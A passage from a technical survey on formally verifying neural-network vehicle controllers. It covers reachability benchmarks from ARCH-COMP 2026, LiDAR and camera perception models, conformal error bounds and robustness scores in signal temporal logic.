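Let b be 8 m/s² and k be 1 per second. At 20 m/s, the stopping distance is 25 m. With the obstacle 50 m away, h is 25 m and the network may command any acceleration up to 2 m/s². With the obstacle 30 m away, h is 5 m and the network has to brake at 6 m/s² or harder. The verifier must show that the network's command satisfies the inequality for every combination of D and v in the operating region where h ≥ 0. This check involves only one pass through the network, so branch-and-bound can perform it and no error accumulates over time.

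The resulting proof holds for as long as the car drives, but it assumes that the network reacts continuously, so a controller that updates ten times per second needs an extra margin. A reachability proof covers only the period up to the last time step analyzed.

The drawback is that someone has to find h. The stopping distance suggests one here, but there is no obvious formula for a car that steers around moving traffic, and Akinwande, Katz and colleagues say that certificates are often difficult to compute in practice. Engineers can train a second neural network to serve as h, but the verifier then has to bound both networks and the rate of change of h. A failed check is also hard to interpret, because the controller may be unsafe, or it may be safe but require a different h to prove it.

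### The ARCH-COMP 2026 competition

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four closed-loop tools in an unranked "friendly competition" with 12 benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach, from the developers of α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN with Taylor models. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. immrax uses CROWN with either intervals or polytopes. It models the network as updating its command continuously, whereas the benchmarks hold each command until the next control step.

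The benchmark closest to everyday driving is adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another in its lane. The controller is a network of five layers with 20 neurons each. Every 0.1 seconds, it receives the set speed of 30 m/s, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference between their speeds. It outputs an acceleration command. Both cars move according to

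dx/dt = v

dv/dt = a

da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

where x is the position, v the speed, a the acceleration and c the commanded acceleration. The actual acceleration approaches the command with a lag of about half a second, and the last term represents air drag.

The lead car starts 90 to 110 m along the road, traveling at 32 to 32.2 m/s. The following car starts at 10 to 11 m, traveling at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The lead car then brakes with a commanded acceleration of −2 m/s². Throughout the next five seconds, the gap must be at least 10 m plus 1.4 seconds times the following car's speed, which is 52 m at 30 m/s.

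All four tools proved that the controller meets this specification. CORA took 3.2 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.9, JuliaReach 0.5 and immrax 0.1.

This is a modest result, because the specification is easy to meet. Even from the least favourable starting positions, a following car that ignored the lead car and held a steady 30.2 m/s would be about 67 m behind after five seconds, and the specification requires only 52 m. It would break the requirement only after about 6.6 seconds. The proof therefore shows that the network does not speed up dangerously when the lead car brakes, but it is not evidence that the network brakes in time.

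The tools' results on this and six other problems were as follows. A dash means that the tool has no reported result.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.5 s | verified, 0.1 s |
| Navigation, standard training | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s | could not verify | – |
| Navigation, robust training | verified, 2.3 s | verified, 22 s | verified, 7.6 s | verified, 33 s |
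| Single pendulum | verified, 4.1 s | verified, 0.6 s | verified, 4.1 s | falsified |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | verified, 67 s | verified, 825 s | – |
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown | – |

The running times are only a rough guide to how the methods compare, because the tools are written in different programming languages and their developers tuned the settings for each benchmark. No tool is best on every benchmark. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour on the quadrotor, with the starting set split into 1,024 pieces, but it verified a double pendulum that CORA could not.

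In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another and must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it gets closer. Its motion follows linear equations and is simpler than a car's. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed set grew enormously over the 40 seconds and the result was unknown. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition. The starting set also leaves almost no room for error, because the fastest starting speed is 0.396 m/s and the limit at the closest starting position is 0.403 m/s. Overestimating the speed by 2% is enough to cross that limit. JuliaReach found a proof after its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

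A large number of control steps also makes verification harder. In another benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a cart and updates its command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 steps, compared with 50 for the cruise control. CROWN-Reach could not determine whether the system met its specification, and CORA succeeded only after the set of starting states was shrunk to 40% of its original width in each dimension.

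All networks in the competition have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The benchmarks and nearly all the verdicts were the same as in 2025. The main change was speed, with JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14. The next section covers networks that steer from LiDAR or camera data, which have many more inputs and raise further problems.

### Training controllers that are easier to verify

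In the navigation benchmark, a robot has six seconds to drive around an obstacle and reach a goal. The competition includes two controllers for this task with the same architecture, two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The developers trained one with standard reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network using individual states. They trained the other using whole sets of states, so that it learned to behave well across each set.

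CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and had to split the starting set repeatedly. It verified the robustly trained controller in 2.3 seconds, about 180 times as fast. CROWN-Reach was six times as fast on the robustly trained controller, for which it split the starting set into 25 pieces instead of 640. JuliaReach could verify only the robustly trained controller. These proofs show that both controllers are safe, so robust training made safety easier to verify but did not change the verdict.

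Li and colleagues describe a more direct approach called certified training. Linear relaxation consists of ordinary arithmetic, so an algorithm can compute how a slight change in each of the network's weights would change the verifier's bound. It can then adjust the weights to improve the bound instead of the score on sampled states. The algorithm keeps a list of regions that together cover the operating domain and splits any region where it fails to push the bound above zero. In a two-dimensional quadrotor task, the resulting controller was five times as fast to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

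Shen and Chou add a penalty for the size of the reachable set to the usual training objective. They start training with short horizons, because the sets may otherwise grow so large early on that the penalty gives no useful direction. On their drone and on a robot that pushes objects, this method made the computed sets much smaller and reduced accuracy only slightly.

The gains come from a small number of tasks. A controller described as robust still has to be verified. In the double pendulum benchmark, the "more robust" controller violated its specification, while the "less robust" one met its own. The comparison is not quite fair, because the "more robust" controller had to stay within tighter limits.

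### What the three verdicts mean

"Verified" means that the tool has proved the formal guarantee, which covers only the stated starting states and time horizon. The cruise control proof does not cover a lead car that brakes at 4 m/s², what happens in the sixth second, or a car that starts 70 m behind. It also does not show that the equations describe a real car.

Details of the model can change the verification result. Three tools verified the single pendulum with commands held constant between control steps, but an analysis with immrax showed that the controller fails when commands update continuously. In a benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance, CORA verified one case assuming the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, but falsified it assuming the pilot always picks the worst.

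A proof also requires a sound tool, meaning one that never reports a property as proven without having proven it. Programming errors and rounding can both make a tool unsound, which is one reason VNN-COMP penalizes wrong answers heavily. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds if an extensive search finds no counterexample. Its developer calls such answers high-confidence but unsound, and they are closer to test results than to proofs.

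"Falsified" means that at least one permitted starting state leads to a violation. An ordinary simulation cannot quite establish this because it approximates the motion and rounds its numbers, so a narrow violation might be an artefact. CORA and JuliaReach therefore compute a small guaranteed enclosure around the violating run and check that the enclosure itself leaves the safe region. A falsified verdict does not measure how common failures are. CROWN-Reach falsified the "more robust" double pendulum with a run from the extreme corner of the starting set, and the controller might succeed from almost all the other starting states or from almost none.

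"Unknown" means that the tool found neither a proof nor a violation, not that the controller is dangerous. CORA's result for the other double pendulum was unknown, yet two other tools proved that controller safe. Engineers can respond by splitting the starting set further, allowing more time, trying another tool or retraining the network. They can also verify a smaller starting set, but the proof may then cover very little. JuliaReach verified the quadrotor only after its developers narrowed the six uncertain starting values to a hundredth of their original ranges, which leaves one trillionth of the original volume.

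## Controllers that steer from LiDAR or camera data

A network that steers from raw sensor data receives a whole laser scan or camera image instead of a few speeds and distances. To bound such a network's commands, a verification tool must first bound the readings that each state could produce, so it needs an equation for the measurement function g. For LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams, the equation follows from geometry if the surroundings are simple. Cameras have no such equation, so researchers either train a second network to imitate the camera or measure the size of the perception errors and prove safety for errors up to that size.

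### Modelling a LiDAR scan

Suppose a straight wall runs past the car at distance d. A ray at angle φ from the perpendicular to the wall returns the distance

y = d / cos φ

A small uncertainty about the car's heading causes a large uncertainty in the LiDAR readings for rays nearly parallel to a wall. If the wall is 1 m away, the perpendicular ray measures 1 m, and turning the car by one degree changes that reading by 0.15 mm. A ray at 75 degrees from the perpendicular measures 3.86 m, and the same turn can change it by 27 cm.

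Corners cause a different problem. A ray that points close to a corner may hit the near wall or just miss it and hit a wall several metres farther away. A verification tool works with a set of positions and headings, so if the ray hits the near wall from some of them and the far wall from others, the tool has to follow both cases separately. Ten such rays could give up to 1,024 combinations in a single step. Many are geometrically impossible, but each remaining case can split again at the next step.

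*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) included a LiDAR model in a closed-loop proof for a robot, but assumed the sensor's orientation never changes. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) attempted the same kind of proof for a car that turns.

### The 2019 racing-car study

Ivanov and colleagues had the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car, drive through hallways joined by right-angle turns, at a constant throttle that brings it to about 2.4 m/s. The network chose only the steering angle, up to 15 degrees either way, ten times per second. They modeled the car's dynamics with the bicycle model and set the angle γ to zero, because most verification tools could not handle the arctangent in the formula for γ.

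The specification required the car to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds, starting anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway. Seven seconds is long enough for the car to take the first turn and get about halfway down the next hallway.

The networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons each. Ivanov and colleagues trained them with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and its more stable successor, TD3. The reward was 10 points for every step without a crash, minus a small penalty for large steering angles on the straights. They included the penalty to produce smoother controllers that are easier to verify.

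A full scan from the car's LiDAR has 1,081 rays, but the networks received only 21, 41 or 61 of them. The verification tool, Verisig, propagated Taylor models through the closed loop. Ivanov and colleagues split the 20 cm range of starting positions into pieces 0.5 cm wide to limit overapproximation, and used narrower pieces if the proof failed.

With 21 rays, Verisig verified seven of the twelve networks, did not finish on four, and crashed on one. With 41 rays, it verified the smaller network on 98 of 100 pieces of the starting range and had not finished the other two after 24 hours. It did not finish on the larger 41-ray network or on either 61-ray network, so the limit was 41 rays, about 4% of a real scan.

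The neural network accounted for only about 10% of the verification time, so a faster method for bounding networks would have saved little. Most of the rest was spent on the plant, especially the LiDAR model. One network with 128 neurons per layer took 63 minutes per piece, with an average of 1.6 cases to follow, while a network half as wide took 144 minutes, with 2.7 cases.

### Runs in a real hallway

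Ivanov and colleagues then tested the twelve 21-ray networks on the physical car, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the modeled one. Each network steered the car through ten 7-second runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten more in the unmodified hallway. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a weaker requirement than the 0.3 m margin in the proofs.

| Network | Verification | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified |
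|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 1 | verified | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 2 | verified | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 3 | unfinished | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 1 | unfinished | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 2 | unfinished | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 3 | unfinished | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 1 | verified | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
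| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 2 | verified | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 3 | verified | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 1 | verified | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 2 | verified | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 3 | tool crashed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In the unmodified hallway, one verified controller was safe in none of its ten runs and another in two, while two controllers that Verisig could not verify were each safe in eight. These results are consistent with the proofs, which assume that every ray returns the distance to the first wall in its path. In practice, a ray that strikes a shiny surface can bounce away, so the sensor detects nothing there. The real scans included readings that are impossible under the model, and the proofs do not cover how the network responds to them. Verisig failed to verify the other two controllers because it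 ran out of time, not because it found them unsafe.

Ivanov and colleagues supported this explanation by making five rays near the turn fail at random in simulation. The first DDPG network in the table was then safe in 24% of runs, and the first TD3 network in 75%. The researchers tried to train a controller that tolerates such faults but did not succeed.

With the reflective surfaces covered, about 90% of all runs were safe. The table lists 91% for the verified networks and 90% for the others, so the verification result did not distinguish good controllers from bad ones. These figures are too close to support the strong correlation between verification and safe behaviour that Ivanov and colleagues report for this setting. The high overall rate does suggest that the LiDAR model is fairly accurate when few rays bounce away. In the unmodified hallway, the training algorithm predicted safety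 much better than the verification result did, with 90% safe runs for TD3 and 37% for DDPG.

Ten runs per network are enough for only some comparisons. The 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for the true probability of a safe run is 0% to 31% for a network with no safe runs out of ten, and 44% to 97% for one with eight. These ranges do not overlap, so the first DDPG network was very probably worse in this hallway than the two unverified ones. But ten runs are too few to distinguish a network with eight safe runs from one with nine, and a network with ten safe runs could still have a true crash probability of 30%.

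### Learning the sensor's faults

One response is to add the faults to the model. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) used 115 recorded runs of the same car to train a network that predicts, from the car's position and heading and the ideal scan, which of the 21 rays would bounce away. The model sets those rays to the sensor's maximum range and leaves the others unchanged. They chose a yes-or-no prediction because a network that outputs distances is continuous. Its output would pass through every distance between a near wall and the maximum range, so the verification tool would have to allow for readings that never occur.

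They checked the fault model by simulating four of the 2019 controllers with it. The version they later used for verification gave 88%, 92%, 98% and 29% safe runs, compared with 80%, 90%, 90% and 0% on the real car. It reproduced the difference between good and bad controllers but overestimated the safety of all four. They had also trained it on all 115 runs, so none were left for an independent test.

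Waite and colleagues then verified one of the TD3 controllers with the fault model in the loop, adding another small network that repairs the scan before the controller receives it. The proof split the starting range into 8,236 pieces, which took an average of three hours each, or about 24,600 hours of computing. Verifying the same controller without faults took about 90 hours in 2019. The fault model's output did not always determine whether a ray would fail, so the tool had to follow an average of 6.9 cases instead of 2.8. The proof applies to a hallway whose faults match the trained model. Waite and colleagues left testing the controller and repair network on the real car for later work.

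### Generated images in place of a camera

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) proposed replacing the camera with a neural network that generates the image, using the example of an aircraft that relies on a wing camera to taxi down a runway. This network was the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Its inputs were the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers, called latents, that account for differences between images taken in the same state.

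Connecting the generator to the controller produces one larger network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. The methods of the previous section can bound this network's outputs. The 2021 work used them to prove that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting states, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

Later work applied this approach to a car's emergency braking in the CARLA simulator. A perception network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and a controller brakes 20 times per second. In 2025, Feiyang Cai, Chuchu Fan and Stanley Bak divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to verify each one, using a greyscale GAN in place of the camera. They reached no verdict on 38% of the cells. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural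 Feedback Systems* (2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett resolved all 10,000, verifying 6,536 and falsifying 3,464. Backward analysis, which starts from the unsafe region, settled more than half of the verified cells. The whole computation took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

This GAN's poor images limit what even a complete set of verdicts can show. They scored 0.45 against CARLA's own greyscale frames on a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. Akinwande and colleagues therefore trained a different generator for colour images, which scored 0.82, compared with 0.49 for the earlier colour GAN. Unlike a GAN's latents, the new generator's latents represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof over a range of latent values covers a known range of conditions. With this generator, they resolved over 80% of the colour version of the benchmark,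 and nearly all of the remaining cells were not yet analysed.

That result required a simpler perception network than the benchmark's original. In a separate comparison with a 10-hour limit, the procedure verified 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with the original. The original was more accurate, with an average distance error of 17 cm, compared with 38 cm for the simpler network. Engineers may therefore have to choose between a more accurate perception network and one they can verify.

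Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the latents, so their generator produces exactly one image for each state. Compared with a GAN under the same verification method, it made the reachable sets between 2 and 637 times smaller. Because each state has only one image, the model leaves out changes in lighting and weather, and the proof doesn't cover them.

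Even so, the images caused most of the remaining excess width. Geng, Zhang and colleagues separated the excess due to the generator and controller from the excess due to the equations of motion. The generator and controller contributed 67% to 78% on average, depending on the benchmark, and their share was larger for larger starting sets.

They reduced the excess by simulating a few runs and splitting the starting set along whichever starting value most changes the controller's later commands. In one test, the controller balanced a pole on a moving cart. Splitting along the cart's initial speed helps there because the speed doesn't show in the first image but changes the cart's position in later ones. Within the 800-second limit, the undecided share of the starting set fell to 8.2%, compared with 21.9% when the tool halved every dimension at once. On a braking task in CARLA, the undecided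 share fell from 80.6% to 55.6%. All these certificates hold for a loop in which the generator replaces the camera. Geng, Zhang and colleagues and Akinwande and colleagues both say that they checked the generator's accuracy only by measurement.

### Statistical bounds on perception error

The alternative is to leave the camera or LiDAR out of the proof and describe only its effect. Suppose the perception network estimates the car's distance from its path, and the estimate equals the true distance plus an error v. If v never exceeds some bound, a tool can compute the reachable set for every error up to that bound. Split conformal prediction is one way to get the bound from data.

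Engineers first set aside N calibration runs that they did not use to train the network. From each run they compute a score, here the largest perception error during the run. They sort the scores from smallest to largest, choose an allowed failure probability α and take as their bound the score in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than N, the bound is infinite, because there are too few runs. Otherwise, the score of a new run is at most the bound with probability at least 1 − α. For α = 5%, 19 runs give k = 19, the largest score, which is the 19-drive guarantee from the first section. With 1,000 runs, k is 951.

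The method assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this requirement. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. Exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to take any of the N + 1 positions in the ranking, and the formula follows from this. The data is split because a network usually makes smaller errors on runs it trained on, so those runs would not be exchangeable with a new one.

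Successive errors within one run are not exchangeable either, so each run contributes only one score. But a single bound for the whole run is looser than necessary in most places if the errors are large in only a few. The racing car's LiDAR errors, for example, are concentrated near the corner.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into regions and computes a separate error bound for each. The bound for region i is based on the largest error in that region from each calibration run and has an allowed failure probability αᵢ. These probabilities add up to α, so the probability that a new run's error exceeds the bound in at least one region is at most α. A reachability tool applies each region's bound whenever the car might be in that region. The true trajectory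 therefore stays inside the computed sets with probability at least 1 − α.

Geng, Waite and colleagues tested the method with α = 5% on two systems and compared it with an earlier method whose bound varies over time instead of over the state. The first system was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car climbs a hill, here guided by blurred images. With seven regions, the reachable sets had a total width of 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best time-based result, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48. With only two regions, the method did worse than the time-based one.

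The second system was a simulated F1/10 car with 21 rays. A neural network and a statistical filter estimated its position relative to a reference path, but the controller was a simple rule that always steered fully left or fully right. The gain was small, as the total area of the reachable sets was 2.46 m² instead of 2.47 m², and the car provably stayed 21 cm from the walls instead of 20 cm. Both distances are shorter than the 30 cm margin of the 2019 proofs.

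Most of the difficulty again came from the growing number of cases. Whenever the sign of the estimated error was uncertain, the tool had to follow both a full left and a full right turn. Geng, Waite and colleagues limited the number of cases by merging similar ones, which makes the sets somewhat larger than necessary. With at most 25 cases per step, the proof took 49 hours and guaranteed a clearance of only 9 cm from the walls. With at most 50, it took 74 hours and guaranteed 20 cm.

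The guarantee holds only if the starting positions and perception errors follow the same distribution as in the calibration runs. A new hallway with shiny surfaces that the calibration runs lacked would bring back the problem of 2019. The controller must also stay the same, because a different one would take the car through other states. Finally, the car must obey the bicycle model exactly, because the statistical part of the guarantee covers only perception.

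Higher confidence requires far more data. At α = 5%, up to one run in 20 may leave the computed sets, and each run lasts only five seconds. Reaching α = 0.1%, split equally across nine regions, would require about 9,000 calibration runs through each region. With fewer runs, the formula gives an infinite bound.

The calibration runs are themselves closed-loop drives, so they can also be used to bound the probability of a collision directly. If none of 1,000 such drives hit a wall, the simple method from the first section bounds that probability at 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This is lower than 5%, and the method needs no equations of motion. Unlike counting collisions, the hybrid method proves that the car is safe from every starting position and under every sequence of errors, including sequences that never occurred in the data, as long as the perception error stays within its bounds. Cleaveland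 and colleagues used a purely statistical method to estimate risk for the same car.

Conformal prediction can also account for the difference between generated camera images and the originals. In an early version of their work, Geng, Zhang and colleagues ran each system twice from the same starting states, once with the simulator's own images and once with generated ones. They used the largest gap between the two trajectories as the score and enlarged the final reachable set by the resulting 95% bound. This reduced the share of successful starting cells that the method could certify from 96% to 94% for Mountain Car, and from 85% to 13% for the pole on the cart, where small differences grow quickly. In the current version, they leave this step to future work.

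The 95% in these results is an average over the whole distribution of starting states. It does not hold separately for each certified cell, because the 5% of runs that exceed the bound may all begin in the same few cells.

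## Measuring how narrowly a drive met its requirement

A yes-or-no verdict is the same for a car that keeps to the middle of its lane and one that nearly leaves it. For a finer measure, engineers write the specification in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements about measured quantities over time, and compute a robustness value for the trajectory. The value is positive if the trajectory meets the specification and negative if it violates it, and its size indicates by how much. For simple requirements, the value is an exact margin in metres, but it is a poor measure of harm.

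### Writing requirements as formulas

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, builds requirements from predicates, which are conditions on the state at one instant, such as "the speed is at most 14 m/s". "Not", "and", "or" and "if" combine predicates as in ordinary logic, and three operators add time. G[a,b] φ ("always") means that φ holds at every time between a and b seconds from now. F[a,b] φ ("eventually") means that φ holds at one or more of those times. φ U[a,b] ψ ("until") means that ψ holds at one of those times and φ holds from now until then, as when a car must stay below 30 km/h until it leaves a school zone.

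The driving requirements below concern the cross-track error e, the car's distance from its path. Lindemann and colleagues compute it from waypoints, a series of points that mark the path. If the car is at distance w from the nearest waypoint, and θ is the angle between the line to the car and the line to the next waypoint, then

e = w · sin θ

A car 3 m from the waypoint at an angle of 30 degrees has a cross-track error of 1.5 m. The sign of e shows which side of the path the car is on, so the formulas use its absolute value. The requirement that the error never exceeds 2.25 m becomes

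G[0,∞) ( |e| ≤ 2.25 )

Lindemann and colleagues chose 2.25 m by looking at the errors of the controller that their networks learned from. Another of their requirements is that after any excursion beyond 1.25 m, the car returns within 5 s and stays for 5 s:

G[10,∞) ( |e| ≥ 1.25 ⇒ F[0,5] G[0,5] ( |e| ≤ 1.25 ) )

The innermost part, G[0,5], means that the car stays within 1.25 m for five seconds, and F[0,5] means that this stretch must begin within five seconds. The arrow means "if … then", and the outer G applies the condition at every moment after the first ten seconds, which give the car time to settle onto its path.

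### From a verdict to a number

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, replaced the yes-or-no rules of a closely related logic with arithmetic. The value of a predicate is the distance from its threshold, so |e| ≤ 2.25 has the value 2.25 − |e|. The values of longer formulas follow from those of their parts:

| Formula | Robustness value |
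|---|---|
| not φ | the value of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest value of φ in the window |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest value of φ in the window |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for each time in the window, the smaller of ψ's value then and φ's lowest value before then; the result is the largest of these |

The score takes the minimum over parts of a requirement that must all hold, and the maximum over parts where one is enough. For the 2.25 m requirement, the score is the smallest margin during the run, so a run with a peak error of 2.0 m scores 0.25, and one with a peak of 2.4 m scores −0.15.

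The recovery requirement takes more steps. Consider a shortened version, with one measurement per second and no settling period:

G ( |e| ≥ 1.25 ⇒ F[0,2] G[0,1] ( |e| ≤ 1.25 ) )

"If φ then ψ" is the same as "not φ, or ψ", so its value is the larger of the current margin (1.25 − |e|) and the value of the return condition.

| Time (s) | Error (m) | Margin | Stays: smallest margin, now and 1 s later | Returns: largest "stays" value in the next 2 s | Larger of margin and "returns" |
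|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.25 | −0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.6 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.45 | – | – |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.55 | – | – | – |

The dashes mark entries that would need measurements after the end of the trace. The outer "always" takes the smallest number in the last column, so the run scores 0.15. That number comes from the excursion at 1 s. The car had until 3 s to return, and by then it was 15 cm inside the limit. If its error then had been 1.3 m, the run would have scored −0.05. If the car had instead strayed 3 m from its path at 2 s, the score would still be 0.15, because this specification limits only how long an excursion lasts.

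### The exact margin and the computed one

Fainekos and Pappas also define an exact margin, the robustness degree. They measure the distance between two trajectories as the largest gap between them at any one time. For a run that meets its specification, the robustness degree is the distance to the nearest trajectory that violates the specification. If the degree is 0.25 m, the run would still meet the specification under any disturbance that shifts the car by less than 0.25 m at every moment. The degree is hard to compute because it requires a description of every violating trajectory, whereas the robustness value can be computed from the run alone.

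The robustness value of a satisfying run never exceeds its degree. Suppose a second trajectory stays within a distance Δ of the first. The value of each predicate is a distance, so it differs by at most Δ between the two. Taking minimums, maximums or negations of these values cannot push the difference above Δ, so the value of the whole formula also differs by at most Δ, however deeply its parts are nested. Cleaveland and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. If a run has a robustness value of 0.25, every trajectory that stays less than 25 cm away still has a positive value and meets the specification, so the nearest violation is at least 25 cm away.

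The value can be smaller than the degree. If a specification requires the car's offset at every moment to be either between −1 and 2 m or between −2 and 1 m, the two ranges together allow anything between −2 and 2 m. A car that stays at 0 is therefore 2 m from a violation, so the degree is 2 m. But the car is only 1 m from the nearest edge of each range, and the value is the larger of those two distances, which is 1 m. Fainekos and Pappas give a formula that no trajectory can violate, "the offset is at least 0 or at most 0", for which the same car's value is zero.

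They prove that the score equals the margin for satisfying runs if the formula combines its predicates using only "and" and "always". The 2.25 m requirement has this form, so a score of 0.25 is the exact margin. The recovery requirement contains "eventually" and an implicit "or", so its score may understate the margin.

For violating runs, the value can understate how badly the run violates the requirement. If the car had to leave both of the ranges above at some point, a car that stays at 0 would score −1, although it would have to move 2 m to comply. Lindemann and colleagues set the degree to zero for every violating run. The value then never exceeds the degree, but the degree no longer measures how bad a violation is.

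These guarantees also assume a complete trajectory, but a simulator or sensor records it only at intervals. If a car moves sideways at no more than 2 m/s and the simulator records its position every 0.1 s, the error between two records can be up to 10 cm larger than at the nearest one. A recorded score of 0.25 for the 2.25 m requirement then guarantees a true margin of only 15 cm.

### Brief and lasting violations

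Because the score is a minimum over time, it can depend on a single moment. A car that reaches 2.0 m scores 0.25 whether it stays there for a tenth of a second or a minute. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard value also does not distinguish one glitch from repeated violations.

The score can also fail to reflect timing. Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, give the example of an airbag that must open within 10 ms of heavy braking. Opening after 1 ms is clearly better than opening after 9.99 ms, but the standard rules give both the same score. They propose an averaged "eventually" operator, which averages the best value reached so far over the window. If the signal is −1 before the airbag opens and 1 afterwards, the early airbag scores 0.9 and the late one 0.001.

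Averaging lets good moments cancel bad ones. If a car's margins at three moments are 1.0, 1.0 and −0.2 m, the average is 0.6 m, although the car violated its requirement. Akazaki and Hasuo therefore keep separate positive and negative scores. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019), which adds up the margins over time, needs two scores for the same reason. Having two scores is inconvenient for risk assessment, where each run should have one number. According to *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020), most of the alternatives proposed shortly before that paper gave up the link between the score's sign and whether the car met its requirement, in order to make computation easier.

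Time robustness measures the margin in seconds instead. If a car must reach 80 km/h within 10 s and does so after 4 s, it could have been 6 s later and still complied. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) distinguishes this from the usual margin, which it calls spatial. The time margin does not measure how far above 80 km/h the car got, so engineers who also care about that need the spatial margin too.

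Chen and colleagues add a new operator to the language and keep the standard rules for existing formulas. The operator requires a condition to hold for a minimum total time within a window, for example an error below 1.25 m for at least 55 seconds of every minute. They argue that earlier remedies restricted which formulas engineers could write or made the intention behind them harder to see. Engineers who use the new operator must decide in advance how much time outside the limit is acceptable.

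### Metres against radians

Lindemann and colleagues also test the requirement that if the car is more than 1.25 m to one side of its path, then within two seconds it must point back toward the path, or at least parallel to it, for one second. The formula compares an offset in metres with an angle in radians, so the choice of units affects the result.

Suppose a requirement applies once a car is 1.25 m from its path. At one moment the car is 1.05 m away and driving parallel to the path, so it is 0.20 m short of that distance and scores 0.20. At another moment it is 1.40 m away but heading back toward the path at a steady angle of 0.1 radians, which scores 0.10. The first moment looks safer, but if angles are measured in degrees, the second scores 5.7 and looks far safer. Changing the unit doesn't change the sign of the score, which determines whether the requirement was met.

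Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) say in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* that a value mixing units in this way has no direct physical meaning. Mixing units also causes problems in falsification, where a search algorithm uses the value to find a failing run. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) calls this the scale problem and notes that the choice of units can affect the search's efficiency.

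The usual remedy is to divide each quantity by its range before combining them. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes this as essential in practice. In its example, a robot must be past position 5 on a scale of 10 and have more than 30% battery. At position 6, the unscaled score is 1 whether the battery is at 31% or 100%, because the battery's margin is never smaller than the position's.

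Scaling can change which of two runs counts as closer to a violation. A run with 0.2 m left of a possible 2 m has 10% of its margin, while a run with 0.3 m left of a possible 6 m has 5%, so the second run ranks as closer after scaling even though it is farther from a violation in metres. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), which scales values to between 0 and 1, acknowledges such reversals. A scaled score is also no longer a distance, so engineers cannot tell directly from it how large a disturbance the car can tolerate.

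### Margin and harm

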